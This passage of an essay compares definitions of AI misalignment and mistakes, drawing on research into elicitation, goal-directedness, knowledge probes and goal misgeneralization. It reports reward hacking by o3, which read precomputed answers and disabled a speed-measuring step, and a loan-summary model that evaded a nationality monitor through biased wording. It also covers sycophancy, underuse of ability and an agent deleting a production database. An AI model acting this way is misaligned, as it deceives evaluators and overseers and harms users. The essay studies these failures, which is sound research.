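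The two philosophers include "if it tried" because neither success nor failure is enough by itself to show whether a system has an ability. A person who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery may still fail in bad light, and a model may fail with one prompt and succeed with another. A model may also succeed without having the ability. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but this is no evidence that it can add.

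This account is circular when combined with OpenAI's definition. To find out whether Codex was trying to write correct code, we ask whether it could have written correct code. But to answer that, we have to ask what it would have written if it had been trying.

Harding and Sharadin propose a definition of "trying" that an experimenter can test. A model's output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when the input is altered in ways that matter for X and stays the same under other alterations. A model that is trying to add should change its answer if 23 becomes 24, but not if the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. It can pass this test and still get the sum wrong. The evaluator discards the outputs that were not attempts and checks how reliably the model succeeds on the rest.

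The Codex experiment resembles this test. Bugs in three unrelated functions changed how Codex wrote a fourth, although they were irrelevant to writing it correctly. This suggests that its outputs were not directed purely at correct code. But a model that was trying to write correct code and got distracted would also fail the test. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour leaves several explanations open, and that researchers may need to examine a model's internal workings to choose between them.

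Their account also separates two kinds of improvement that OpenAI's definition groups together. Giving a model worked examples can get it to attempt the right task. Asking it to write out its reasoning before it answers makes it more likely to succeed at a task it was already attempting. Under OpenAI's definition, either improvement is evidence of a latent ability, so either can make the original failure count as misalignment, even though a model that needed to write out its reasoning may already have been attempting the right task.

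### How much elicitation is enough?

Researchers try to avoid this circularity by *elicitation*, which means using prompts, further training or tools to find out the best a system can do. They do not need to know whether the model was trying before, because they can do their best to make it try now. If a reworded prompt or a little training produces good work, the model probably had the ability already.

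It is hard to decide how much training a test of ability should allow, because with enough training a model will learn skills that it did not have. Harding and Sharadin argue that there is no difference in kind between adjusting an existing model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. Chen and colleagues allow training on "a much smaller quantity of data than used in pre-training", but do not say how much smaller. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) sets a stricter limit. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) brings it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training. So if a model fails a task by default but succeeds after training on a thousand examples, its failure could count as misalignment by Chen and colleagues' standard and as incompetence by that of *The Master Key Hypothesis*.

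The largest version of Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in the full set with one attempt at each, and 37.7% after further training on correct, self-contained functions. Under this definition, its earlier failures on the additional problems were alignment failures if the training only brought out what Codex could already do, and competence failures if the training taught it something new.

Repeated attempts raise a similar question about whether a model is capable of solving a problem it rarely gets right. With 100 attempts at each problem, the original model found a correct solution to 70.2% of them. For one problem, its chance of success on a single attempt was one in 200. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats capability as a probability of success and sets two thresholds, one below which a task is effectively impossible for the model and one above which the model can solve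 it reliably. This excludes lucky guesses, but someone still has to choose the thresholds.

Treating capability as a probability helps with version 6 of the deleted folder example. Suppose the agent writes the wrong folder name once in every thousand deletions, and neither prompting nor modest training lowers that rate. Then one error in a thousand is the best it can do, and a single slip is not evidence that it was holding back. If a simple reminder to check the name lowers the rate, the definition by ability counts at least some of the slips as misalignment. Either way, the verdict depends on the agent's error rate over many runs, so a single deletion can't settle it.

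Elicitation can also fail to bring out an ability that exists. Barnes thought that one of the best available ways to show that a model couldn't do a task was to train it on a reward for the task and find that it still failed. But a model that had the skill and resisted every attempt to elicit it would look the same as a model without the skill. Harding and Sharadin consider a related case, a model trained so effectively against hate speech that no prompt could get it to try to produce any. It seems natural to say that the training removed the ability, but it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They accept that this is a problem for their account.

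Elicitation has no natural stopping point, so reporting how much of it a task took is more informative than a yes or no on whether the system could do the task. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how hard a capability is to bring out by the computing power spent on further training. A failure that disappears with one extra sentence in the prompt is then much better evidence of unused ability than one that takes weeks of training to remove.

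### Measuring unused ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a way to estimate how much of its ability a model uses without training it at all. They tested the model on the parts of a task separately, calculated how well it should do on the whole, and compared this with how well it did. They call the result *goal-directedness*:

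GD = (actual score − random score) / (score at full ability − random score)

A model that uses all the ability it showed on the parts scores 1, even if that ability is low, and one that does no better than random choices scores 0. Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high on average, the model's measured ability should produce one of 17 cm, and the model actually builds one of 16.5 cm. It beat random choices by 1.5 cm when it should have beaten them by 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

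The tasks took place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so a careful model would take several readings and average them. Everitt and colleagues separately asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which a builder with errors of that size always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. They used the simulated towers to calculate the score the model would get if it used its full ability.

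Three other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the first, the model knew the heights and only had to name the best division. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. The third added the noisy measurements. The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with each number of blocks.

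Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then built the towers without doing so. The towers were not the best possible.

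The results also showed that poor performance does not always mean unused ability. No model was perfect on the task with random disturbances, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high goal-directedness because they did about as well as their separate skills predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified tower when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the other models on the full task.

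Everitt and colleagues tested whether the models did worse simply because the conversation grew longer. When they led the Gemini models through the parts of the task one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than on the undivided task, so length was not the full explanation. They also found that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, while telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the model fell far short of what its measured abilities predicted.

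The scores describe eight models from 2024 and early 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. The method remains useful because it relies on an ability the model has already shown, instead of an open-ended search for hidden ability. It assumes, among other things, that the model understands how the parts fit together. Otherwise, a failure of planning will look like a lack of effort. Judging by the logs, the models nearly always did understand, although on three of the four tasks they needed prompting to consider that their first arrangement might not be the best.

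The method also assumes that a small task requires less goal-directedness than a large one. A model that took too few measurements in both tasks would seem less able than it was and could get a perfect score for goal-directedness. Measuring ability still requires an assumption about how hard the model tries, but that assumption is now a fairly plausible one about short tasks.

A low score also doesn't show why a model held back. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt. They note that developers may also have trained the models to keep their outputs short and finish quickly, which could conflict with measuring a block ten times. A model that stopped early for this reason would fail the user by following its developer's preference. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore combines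 tests of behaviour with probes, which are small programs used to look for information about the goal in a model's internal activity.

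## The definition by knowledge: causing harm the system knew was unwanted

Researchers at Google DeepMind also rely on probes in their definition of misalignment, which is based on what a system knows. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, whose lead author is Rohin Shah, a system is misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the intent of its developer. Harm is a mistake when the system did not know that its outputs would cause harm the developer did not intend. For example, an AI agent running a power grid may overload a transmission line and burn it out because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.

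Harm counts as a mistake only if it also meets two other conditions. The user must not have asked for it, since that would make it misuse, and the system must have caused it through a fairly short series of outputs, which excludes harms that build up slowly through society. DeepMind's researchers drew these boundaries to group risks that call for similar countermeasures, and they say that the groups overlap and do not cover everything. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its weights out of the developer's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse.

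DeepMind's definition refers to the developer's intent, while Christiano's refers to the operator's. In the deleted folder example, the developer is a separate firm from the operator, but a firm that sells an agent for office work presumably wants it to do what customers want. The difference matters more when a developer builds a system to work against its users. If the system works as the developer intended, it is not misaligned by DeepMind's definition, but it is by Christiano's if we take the user to be the operator.

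### What counts as knowing

DeepMind's researchers define misaligned behaviour more precisely as behaviour that causes harm for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system, its training process or both. The system counts as knowing the factor if someone could train a probe to predict it from the model's internal activity, even if the system cannot put it into words. This is a much broader sense of "know" than the everyday one, in which people can usually say what they know. The researchers compare it to a person's unconscious biases, which affect what the person does even if they cannot describe them.

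An *extrinsic reason* lies in the world outside the system. Suppose an AI tells a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the AI. The joke hurts because of a fact the AI didn't have, so telling the joke was a mistake. Version 1 of the deleted folder is a mistake for the same reason.

By contrast, a system that scores loan applications and unfairly rejects more people from a minority group is misaligned, even if it has no goal beyond scoring the next form. Some part of it changes the score according to the applicant's group, and a researcher could in principle find that part. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, also counts. In one study that DeepMind's researchers cite, when users asked a model to comment on an argument and mentioned whether they liked it, the model's verdict agreed with theirs 80% of the time.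 The researchers suggest two intrinsic reasons: human raters may have given better feedback to answers they agreed with, and some part of the trained model may infer the user's opinion and let it influence the verdict. These are examples of their two broad categories, incorrect training inputs and flawed "cognition", meaning the model's own beliefs and goals.

The researchers define knowing this broadly because of the remedy they have in mind, *informed oversight*. If an overseer knew everything the system "knew" when it produced an output, and always judged correctly whether to endorse that output, there could be no misalignment. But the overseer could still miss harm caused by something outside the system, such as a new chemical compound that is destructive in a way the system did not foresee. In effect, the definition counts a failure as misalignment if a perfect inspection of the model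 would have caught it.

One advantage of this definition is that we can often classify a failure without working out the system's motive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses an experiment in which one copy of a model summarised loan applications and another copy made the decision from the summary. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide what it was doing, or it may only have acquired a reflex to write this way. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a reflex but say this needs investigation. If a real lender's system did the same, it would be misaligned under DeepMind's definition either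 way, because nationality influenced the wording and the lender would not endorse that.

However, this means the same label covers both bad habits and strategic deception. Smith and colleagues care about the difference because developers can measure a bad habit and train against it, whereas a system that deceives strategically might also try to defeat the measurement.

### False beliefs that come from training

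DeepMind's researchers also describe an AI that trades on the stock market. Its training rewarded making money and penalised it when it was caught trading on inside information, so it was rewarded for undetected fraud. They suggest that such training might select for a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraudulent step, but they still count this system as misaligned.

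The trader might be aligned under Christiano's definition. If it is trying to make money in ways its developer would accept, but is wrong about which ways those are, it resembles the assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. DeepMind's verdict is plausible because part of the model may track whether an action will be caught, and this may affect its trades. An inspector who found that part would have good reason to doubt that the trader was innocently mistaken about what its developer would accept.

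But the definition is too broad, because it also allows the reason to lie only in the training process. Suppose a misprint in a medical textbook taught a model the wrong dose of a drug. No part of the model holds the right dose, and it would correct itself if someone showed it a better source. Most people would call this ignorance, but on a literal reading of the definition the model is misaligned, because the error comes from an incorrect training input that the designers would not endorse. This seems to conflict with the researchers' remark that mistakes come from a lack of capabilities or information.

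One could repair the definition by requiring that the model have information that conflicts with its output, as the trader does. The model with the wrong dose would then not count as misaligned. But neither would a simple loan-scoring program, which has no information about which factors a lender may fairly consider, and biased loan decisions are one of DeepMind's main examples of misalignment.

Version 2 of the deleted folder raises the same problem. The agent never opened the note, so it did not know that the folder was in use. Under the short definition, which depends on what the system knew, the deletion seems to be a mistake. But the habit of not looking is a property of the agent. If training rewarded speed and never penalised carelessness, that habit is an intrinsic reason that nobody at the company would endorse, and the deletion is misalignment under the longer definition, which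 depends on the reasons for the harm.

### Glue on pizza

As a present-day example of a mistake, DeepMind's researchers cite AI systems that fail to recognise sarcasm and repeat it as serious advice, such as adding glue to make cheese stick to pizza. In the example of the joke at the funeral, the AI lacked a fact about its surroundings, but the system that recommended glue had access to the sarcastic text. The error happened inside the system, where a probe might have found it.

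Such a probe is plausible. *Deep contextualized word representations for detecting sarcasm and irony* (Ilić, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2018) describes a sarcasm detector built on the internal word representations of ELMo, an early language model. The detector achieved the best results at the time on six of seven datasets. If a probe could pick up the sarcasm in the pizza joke from the system's internal activity, then by DeepMind's test the system knew that the advice was not serious, and the standard example of a mistake looks more like misalignment.

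One way to resist this conclusion is to question what the detector shows. Ilić and colleagues trained it on labelled examples, so it may have learned to recognise sarcasm from clues that ELMo encoded but had never combined. Eliciting knowledge by further training raises the same problem. Success with a simple probe trained on few examples is better evidence of knowledge than success with a powerful one trained on many.

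The other is to ask whether the information affected the output. The applicant's group affects the score in the loan case, but the sarcasm in the pizza case did not affect the advice, though it should have. An unused fact is not a reason *for* the output, so the longer definition can treat the advice as a mistake even if the system "knew" about the sarcasm in the wide sense. Experimenters can sometimes tell these cases apart by altering the part of the model's internal activity that carries the information and checking whether the output changes.

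In version 6 of the deleted folder, the agent that slipped at random also knew that deleting the folder would do harm, but this knowledge had no effect when it was needed. The agent could not have predicted the chance event behind the slip, so that event was hardly an intrinsic reason for it.

### Wrong answers despite the right knowledge

Language models very often hold knowledge that their answers don't reflect. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) studied this in three small models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights. The paper separated *hallucinations*, or confident false statements by a model, that are due to ignorance from those that a model produces even though it has the right answer.

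They first asked each model every question six times with a neutral prompt. If the model never gave the correct answer, they recorded ignorance. If it was right all six times, they treated it as knowing the answer, and they left out the cases in between. They then put the questions a model knew into four other kinds of prompt. The mildest told the model to be factual and precise, with one worked example. The harshest placed three other questions with wrong answers before the real one.

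The models got 4% to 24% of these known answers wrong, depending on the model, the prompt and the set of questions. They made errors even when asked to be factual. One model that had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal answered "Arctic fox" after that request.

When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to answer factually regardless of any problems in the text, it corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, but only about 1% to 3% of those due to ignorance. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could also partly tell the two kinds of error apart. So the distinction reflects a difference in the models themselves, not only in how an observer describes the failure.

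*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found that models can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly. In a follow-up, *HACK* (2025), these high-certainty cases made up 9% to 43% of the errors that models made despite having that knowledge. *Inside-Out* (2025) calls knowledge *hidden* if a score computed from a model's internal activity ranks correct answers above wrong ones more accurately than any score based on its outputs. In three models, the internal score showed on average 40% more knowledge than the outputs expressed.

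Larger models have much the same problem. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They asked each question eight times and worked out the share of correct answers, g(q), leaving out the few that they could not clearly mark right or wrong. They then used two standards:

- A model *encodes* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of two tasks that give it the original passage up to the missing fact.
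- A model *knows* the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all of four ordinary questions about it, which vary the wording and the direction.

A model can encode a fact without knowing it. For example, it might correctly complete a passage about where the band Oasis played their first gig, but fail to say which famous band first played at that club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, two leading models in 2025, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts tested but could not recall 25% to 33% without first reasoning in writing. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they encoded but did not otherwise know.

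DeepMind's wide notion of knowing is closer to Calderon and colleagues' idea of encoding. If encoding were enough, the model would know the right answer in many of these errors, and a harmful one could count as misalignment. Yet it is hard to see what aim a model would serve by naming the wrong animal for Greenland. Calderon and colleagues compare the failures to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, which is a problem of competence. To exclude such cases, a definition by knowledge has to require that the information was active when the system produced the output, and preferably that it influenced the output. It is not enough that a probe or a better question can find the information.

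### Asking a model about its own conduct

For a long time, researchers could explain reward hacking by the system's lack of understanding. One early system, trained on a boat-racing game, learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. It had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or what its designers wanted, so it could not know that it was exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

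That explanation is much less convincing for language models. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI testing organisation METR, describes what OpenAI's o3 did when asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched for the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, and returned it. It also switched off a step that the software needed to measure the program's speed. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

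On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits were what users wanted. This makes the ten denials more credible, since o3 did not condemn everything the evaluators asked about. But it also means we cannot assume that a model knew its exploit was unwanted in every case of reward hacking.

METR also tried telling o3 in advance what not to do. On a different task, the evaluators added one of four instructions to the prompt and ran each version 20 times. Rogero (2026) reproduces the results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*.

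| Addition to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per version, a difference of ten percentage points is only two runs, so these instructions had little if any effect. They are better evidence of what o3 knew at the time than its later answers, because they were already in its prompt and made clear that cheating was unwanted. But to know that it was cheating, o3 also had to recognise its own plan as cheating. METR points out that a model may see a task as a game in which finding unusual solutions is part of the challenge. A benchmark study that Rogero cites found that models wrote an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, often presenting the exploit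 as legitimate problem-solving. A model that sees its exploit this way may be like the trader that honestly believes in its own trades.

METR left out one task because the evaluators could not tell whether models were breaking a rule to score better or had forgotten it. The task allowed only a few of the operations in a software library, and the models often used forbidden ones. The rule was in the task's instructions, so "forgotten" probably means the rule had stopped affecting what the model wrote. The model still knew the rule by the wide standard, but it may not have known it by a standard that requires active knowledge.

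For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the system knew the harm was unwanted. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that a test's validity depends on whether the model violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended.

### What a later answer shows

o3's answer of "no" showed that it could recognise the conflict between its plan and the user's intention. The same weights had produced the plan, so o3, unlike the boat-racing system, had the necessary understanding. The answer also helps show that o3 meets the second condition in OpenAI's definition of misalignment, that a model can tell what the user wants.

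It does not show that o3 made this judgement while planning. The evaluators' question directed its attention to the user's intention, which may have played no part in its earlier choices. Smith and colleagues raise a similar doubt about models that play a character. A model that readily drops the role when asked may still have believed in it beforehand. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival Chinese model, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise, but not when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen.

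A later answer need not draw on any memory of the decision, either. The model can read the record of what it did and judge it, as another model could. *Privileged access* means knowing your own states in a way that other people can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can feel but others have to infer from your behaviour. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes counting a model's report about itself as introspection only if it is more accurate than another model's judgement based on the same text. An earlier experiment seemed to show that a model could report its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. But according to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, later work found that the reports followed the style of the text rather than the actual setting.

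Other experiments are more favourable to self-reports. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a study that trained two models to make choices using random weights for different attributes, then asked them in a separate conversation how much each attribute had counted. The models' reports correlated with the true weights at 0.54 and 0.50, while reports from models without this training showed almost no correlation (0.10 and −0.01). The trained models could not have worked out the weights by rereading their choices. But they may have stored a fact about their preferences during training and recalled it later, without observing how they made any particular decision. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) suggests a stricter test, which checks whether the same internal computation produces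 both the decision and the report.

Confessions need particular caution, because a leading question can prompt a system to admit to something it didn't do. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes a new conversation in which ChatGPT was told that it had recommended hiring a giraffe as chief executive, and it apologised for advice it had never given. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, which suggests it knew that it shouldn't delete the database. But in the same message, as Live Science reports, it wrote, "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it." Under DeepMind's definition, the deletion would be misalignment if the first statement is accurate, and a mistake if the second is.

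Evidence from the time of the act avoids many of these problems. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and METR arranged for OpenAI to run a detector over this reasoning in 2,752 past queries to o3. In the flagged examples, METR's reviewers confirmed that o3 had reasoned about reward hacking before it produced its output. Rogero quotes OpenAI models that wrote of a plan to "fudge" a test while they were still deciding what to do. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that monitors can often detect reward hacking from a model's internal activity, even while its text looks harmless. This evidence also comes from the time of the act, but a sign of reward hacking does not quite show that the model knows the behaviour is unwanted.

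An investigator at the booking company should therefore look at what the agent wrote before it deleted the folder. If the agent wrote that the support team was using the folder and that deleting it would satisfy the script, as it might in version 4, that is strong evidence it knew. In version 3, the agent might have written only that the folder was possibly in use. DeepMind's definition does not specify how confident a system must be to count as knowing, so the investigator would still have to decide whether a suspicion was enough.

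## Wrong goals and lost skills in new situations

The definitions by intent, ability and knowledge classify a single failure by its cause. Machine-learning researchers often study instead how a system that worked well in training behaves in situations that training did not cover. If its skills break down, so that it pursues no goal effectively, they call this *capability misgeneralization*. If it keeps its skills but uses them for an unintended goal, they call it *goal misgeneralization*. These two categories seem to correspond to mistakes and misalignment, and experimenters can produce either kind of failure on purpose.

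### Robustness along two axes

A system is robust if it keeps working in conditions that differ from its training. Engineers usually measure this with one number, the drop in the system's score. Vladimir Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, argued that one number can't distinguish a system that breaks from one that competently pursues the wrong objective, because both can get the same low score. He proposed describing robustness along two axes instead, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment".

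More robustness is therefore not always better. If a system has the wrong objective, we may prefer it to become totally confused in a new situation, because one that stayed competent might, for example, hinder attempts to shut it down. Mikulik admitted there was no obvious way to measure the two axes.

Some readers of his note doubted that a pure loss of capability ever occurs, since one can redescribe almost any failure as pursuit of a different objective. Another reader's best counterexample was a robot that has a reward function written into its code and plans by searching through possible movements. In unfamiliar surroundings, the search may fail to find a good plan. The objective hasn't changed, so it is natural to say the robot lacks skill. But an observer who saw only its movements and assumed it planned perfectly would infer a different objective.

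Evan Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, built the two axes into a larger scheme:

intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment

*Impact alignment* means that a system takes no actions that people would judge to be bad or dangerous. A system has *capability robustness* if it performs well on its "behavioral objective", meaning whatever it appears to be optimizing for, even outside its training conditions. A system might also avoid harm without capability robustness.

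Hubinger's definition of intent alignment is stricter than Christiano's. It depends on what would happen if the system pursued its apparent objective without making a mistake. One commenter imagined a robot whose only objective is to beat you at chess. A weak robot would concentrate on good moves, while a powerful one would work out how to drug your tea. Under Hubinger's definition, even the weak robot is misaligned, because it would drug your tea if it pursued its objective perfectly.

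Another commenter raised the case of a well-meaning researcher who unwittingly builds an unaligned AI, a case also on Christiano's list of honest mistakes. The scheme implies that this researcher must lack capability robustness, but the commenter could not see in what sense that was true. Rohin Shah, responding to Hubinger's post for his newsletter, doubted there would be a clear divide. He expected performance to improve smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, and preferred not to separate the two kinds of robustness so sharply.

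### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the first experiments to show the difference, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ended the level and gave a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels that varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" therefore earned the same reward.

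The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agent sometimes touched the coin on the way, so the number of coins it collected is not good evidence that it was pursuing them. In a follow-up, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), the trained agent got the coin only 3.63 percentage points more often than a baseline of 55.5%, and this small advantage may reflect its skill at staying alive. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization* and also tried making the coin invisible. The agent earned almost the same reward as before.

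When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, and randomizing the coin's position in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

But variety does not always work so quickly. In a maze game where a mouse had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues at first always put the cheese in the upper right corner, and the mouse learned to go there. When they then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

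*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows, in theory and in experiments, that maximising average reward over a fixed mix of levels can leave a wrong goal in place. Levels that reveal the difference between the wrong goal and the intended one may be too rare to affect the average much. The paper recommends minimising the agent's worst regret, which is the gap between the reward it could have earned and the reward it did earn. This gives more weight to levels where pursuing the wrong goal loses a lot of reward, but current versions of the method do not prevent the problem in every case. Developers also still have to think of including levels where the coin has moved.

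A further test by Langosco and colleagues makes it harder to say what the CoinRun agent's goal was. The agent had two parts: an *actor*, which chose its moves, and a *critic*, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic's estimate was highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The researchers then made the end wall passable. If the actor had sought the states the critic rated highest, the agent would have stayed at the wall. Instead, it kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The coin had little effect on either the actor or the critic.

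### An agent or a device?

To illustrate the other kind of failure, a loss of skill, Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of the agent's images in CoinRun. This makes the level harder for the agent to perceive, whatever its goal is.

To separate the two kinds of failure formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that a system takes. It might be an *agent*, which chooses moves to earn some reward R, or a *device*, which follows a fixed rule d for turning each observation into a move. They calculate how likely the path is under each explanation:

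p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), added up over all rewards R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), added up over all rules d

Here η is the plausibility of each reward or rule before anyone has seen the path. The system's goal has misgeneralized if the system earns little of the intended reward in the new situation and, on average, p_agent is greater than p_device, meaning that its behaviour is better explained as pursuing a goal than as following a rule.

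They tested this on paths across a 20-by-20 grid. A path that went directly to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent's, as did a path that found the goal wherever it was. A path that wandered at random unless it crossed a memorised route had a probability of 0.07. The researchers constructed all these paths to imitate different kinds of success and failure, so the test shows only that the definition handles clear cases. They acknowledge that sensible values for η are hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

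### Needless questions and bad guides

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would also cover systems trained without reinforcement learning. They added the requirement that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They took their test of capability from the Codex paper by Chen and colleagues, so their definition resembles OpenAI's definition of misalignment. A system's goal misgeneralizes if the system could do what its developers intended but instead does something else well. It need not represent that other goal internally or want to pursue it.

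Shah and colleagues give an example using Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. The prompt showed ten conversations in which the model worked out a sum such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for two unknown values. Gopher then did well on sums with one or three unknowns. But when nothing was unknown, it still asked a question, even though the prompt said to give the answer when all values were known. Given 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?", and answered 8 once the user had told it. The researchers describe Gopher's unintended goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

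Another example shows why the researchers consider a wrong goal more dangerous than lost skills. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and earned a large negative reward, whereas standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

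Goal misgeneralization is distinct from *specification gaming*, in which a system exploits a flaw in the score itself. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the training rewarded. For example, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, gave a user tips on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps it had learned to be informative from harmless questions and then applied that lesson too widely. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so the raters may have rewarded answers like this one.

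### Language models that always choose A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a close equivalent of CoinRun for language models. They trained models on multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A, then tested them on 135 problems with the options shuffled. During training, only correct answers earned the reward for correctness. But on the test, Llama 3.1-8B scored only 31% and chose A 94% of the time, whereas it scored 82% after training on shuffled options.

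Unlike the CoinRun agent, these models wrote out their reasoning. In one case, a model rejected A in its reasoning and then chose it. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 models reached the right answer in their reasoning but chose a wrong option. A simple text search checked for the correct number in the reasoning, which another language model also judged.

| Size of model (weights) | Always-A training, number check | Always-A training, model judge | Shuffled training, model judge |
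|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | 17% | 22% |
| 1.5 billion | 29% | 43% | 11% |
| 3 billion | 19% | 66% | 6% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| 14 billion | 2% | 5% | 3% |

The 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models often kept their mathematical skill without using it to choose an answer, though the two checks gave very different estimates of how often. The smallest model probably could not have solved many of the problems even without the shortcut. The largest two mostly avoided the shortcut, but Llama 3.1-8B did not, so size does not fully explain the difference. Where the reasoning was also wrong, the training may have damaged the skill itself, because it never rewarded good reasoning.

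The habit also appeared outside maths. On one question offering a choice between something harmful and honest work, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose the harmful option 84% of the time when it was option A, and never when it was option B. Testing the model only with the harmful option as A could have made it look malicious, when it was choosing by letter.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, give even clearer evidence that a model can fail without losing a skill. They first trained a small model to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. The questions are the same under both labels. After this training, the model answered as Alice or Bob about equally often. Reinforcement learning on A questions then made it answer as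 Alice, which raised its accuracy on A questions from 40% to 63% but cut its accuracy on B questions from 40% to zero.

In another version, the characters gave the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. The same pattern appeared, and a model is unlikely to give that letter consistently unless it can work out the right answer. Barzdukas and colleagues built these models to fail, and do not expect natural failures to look much like the ones in these models.

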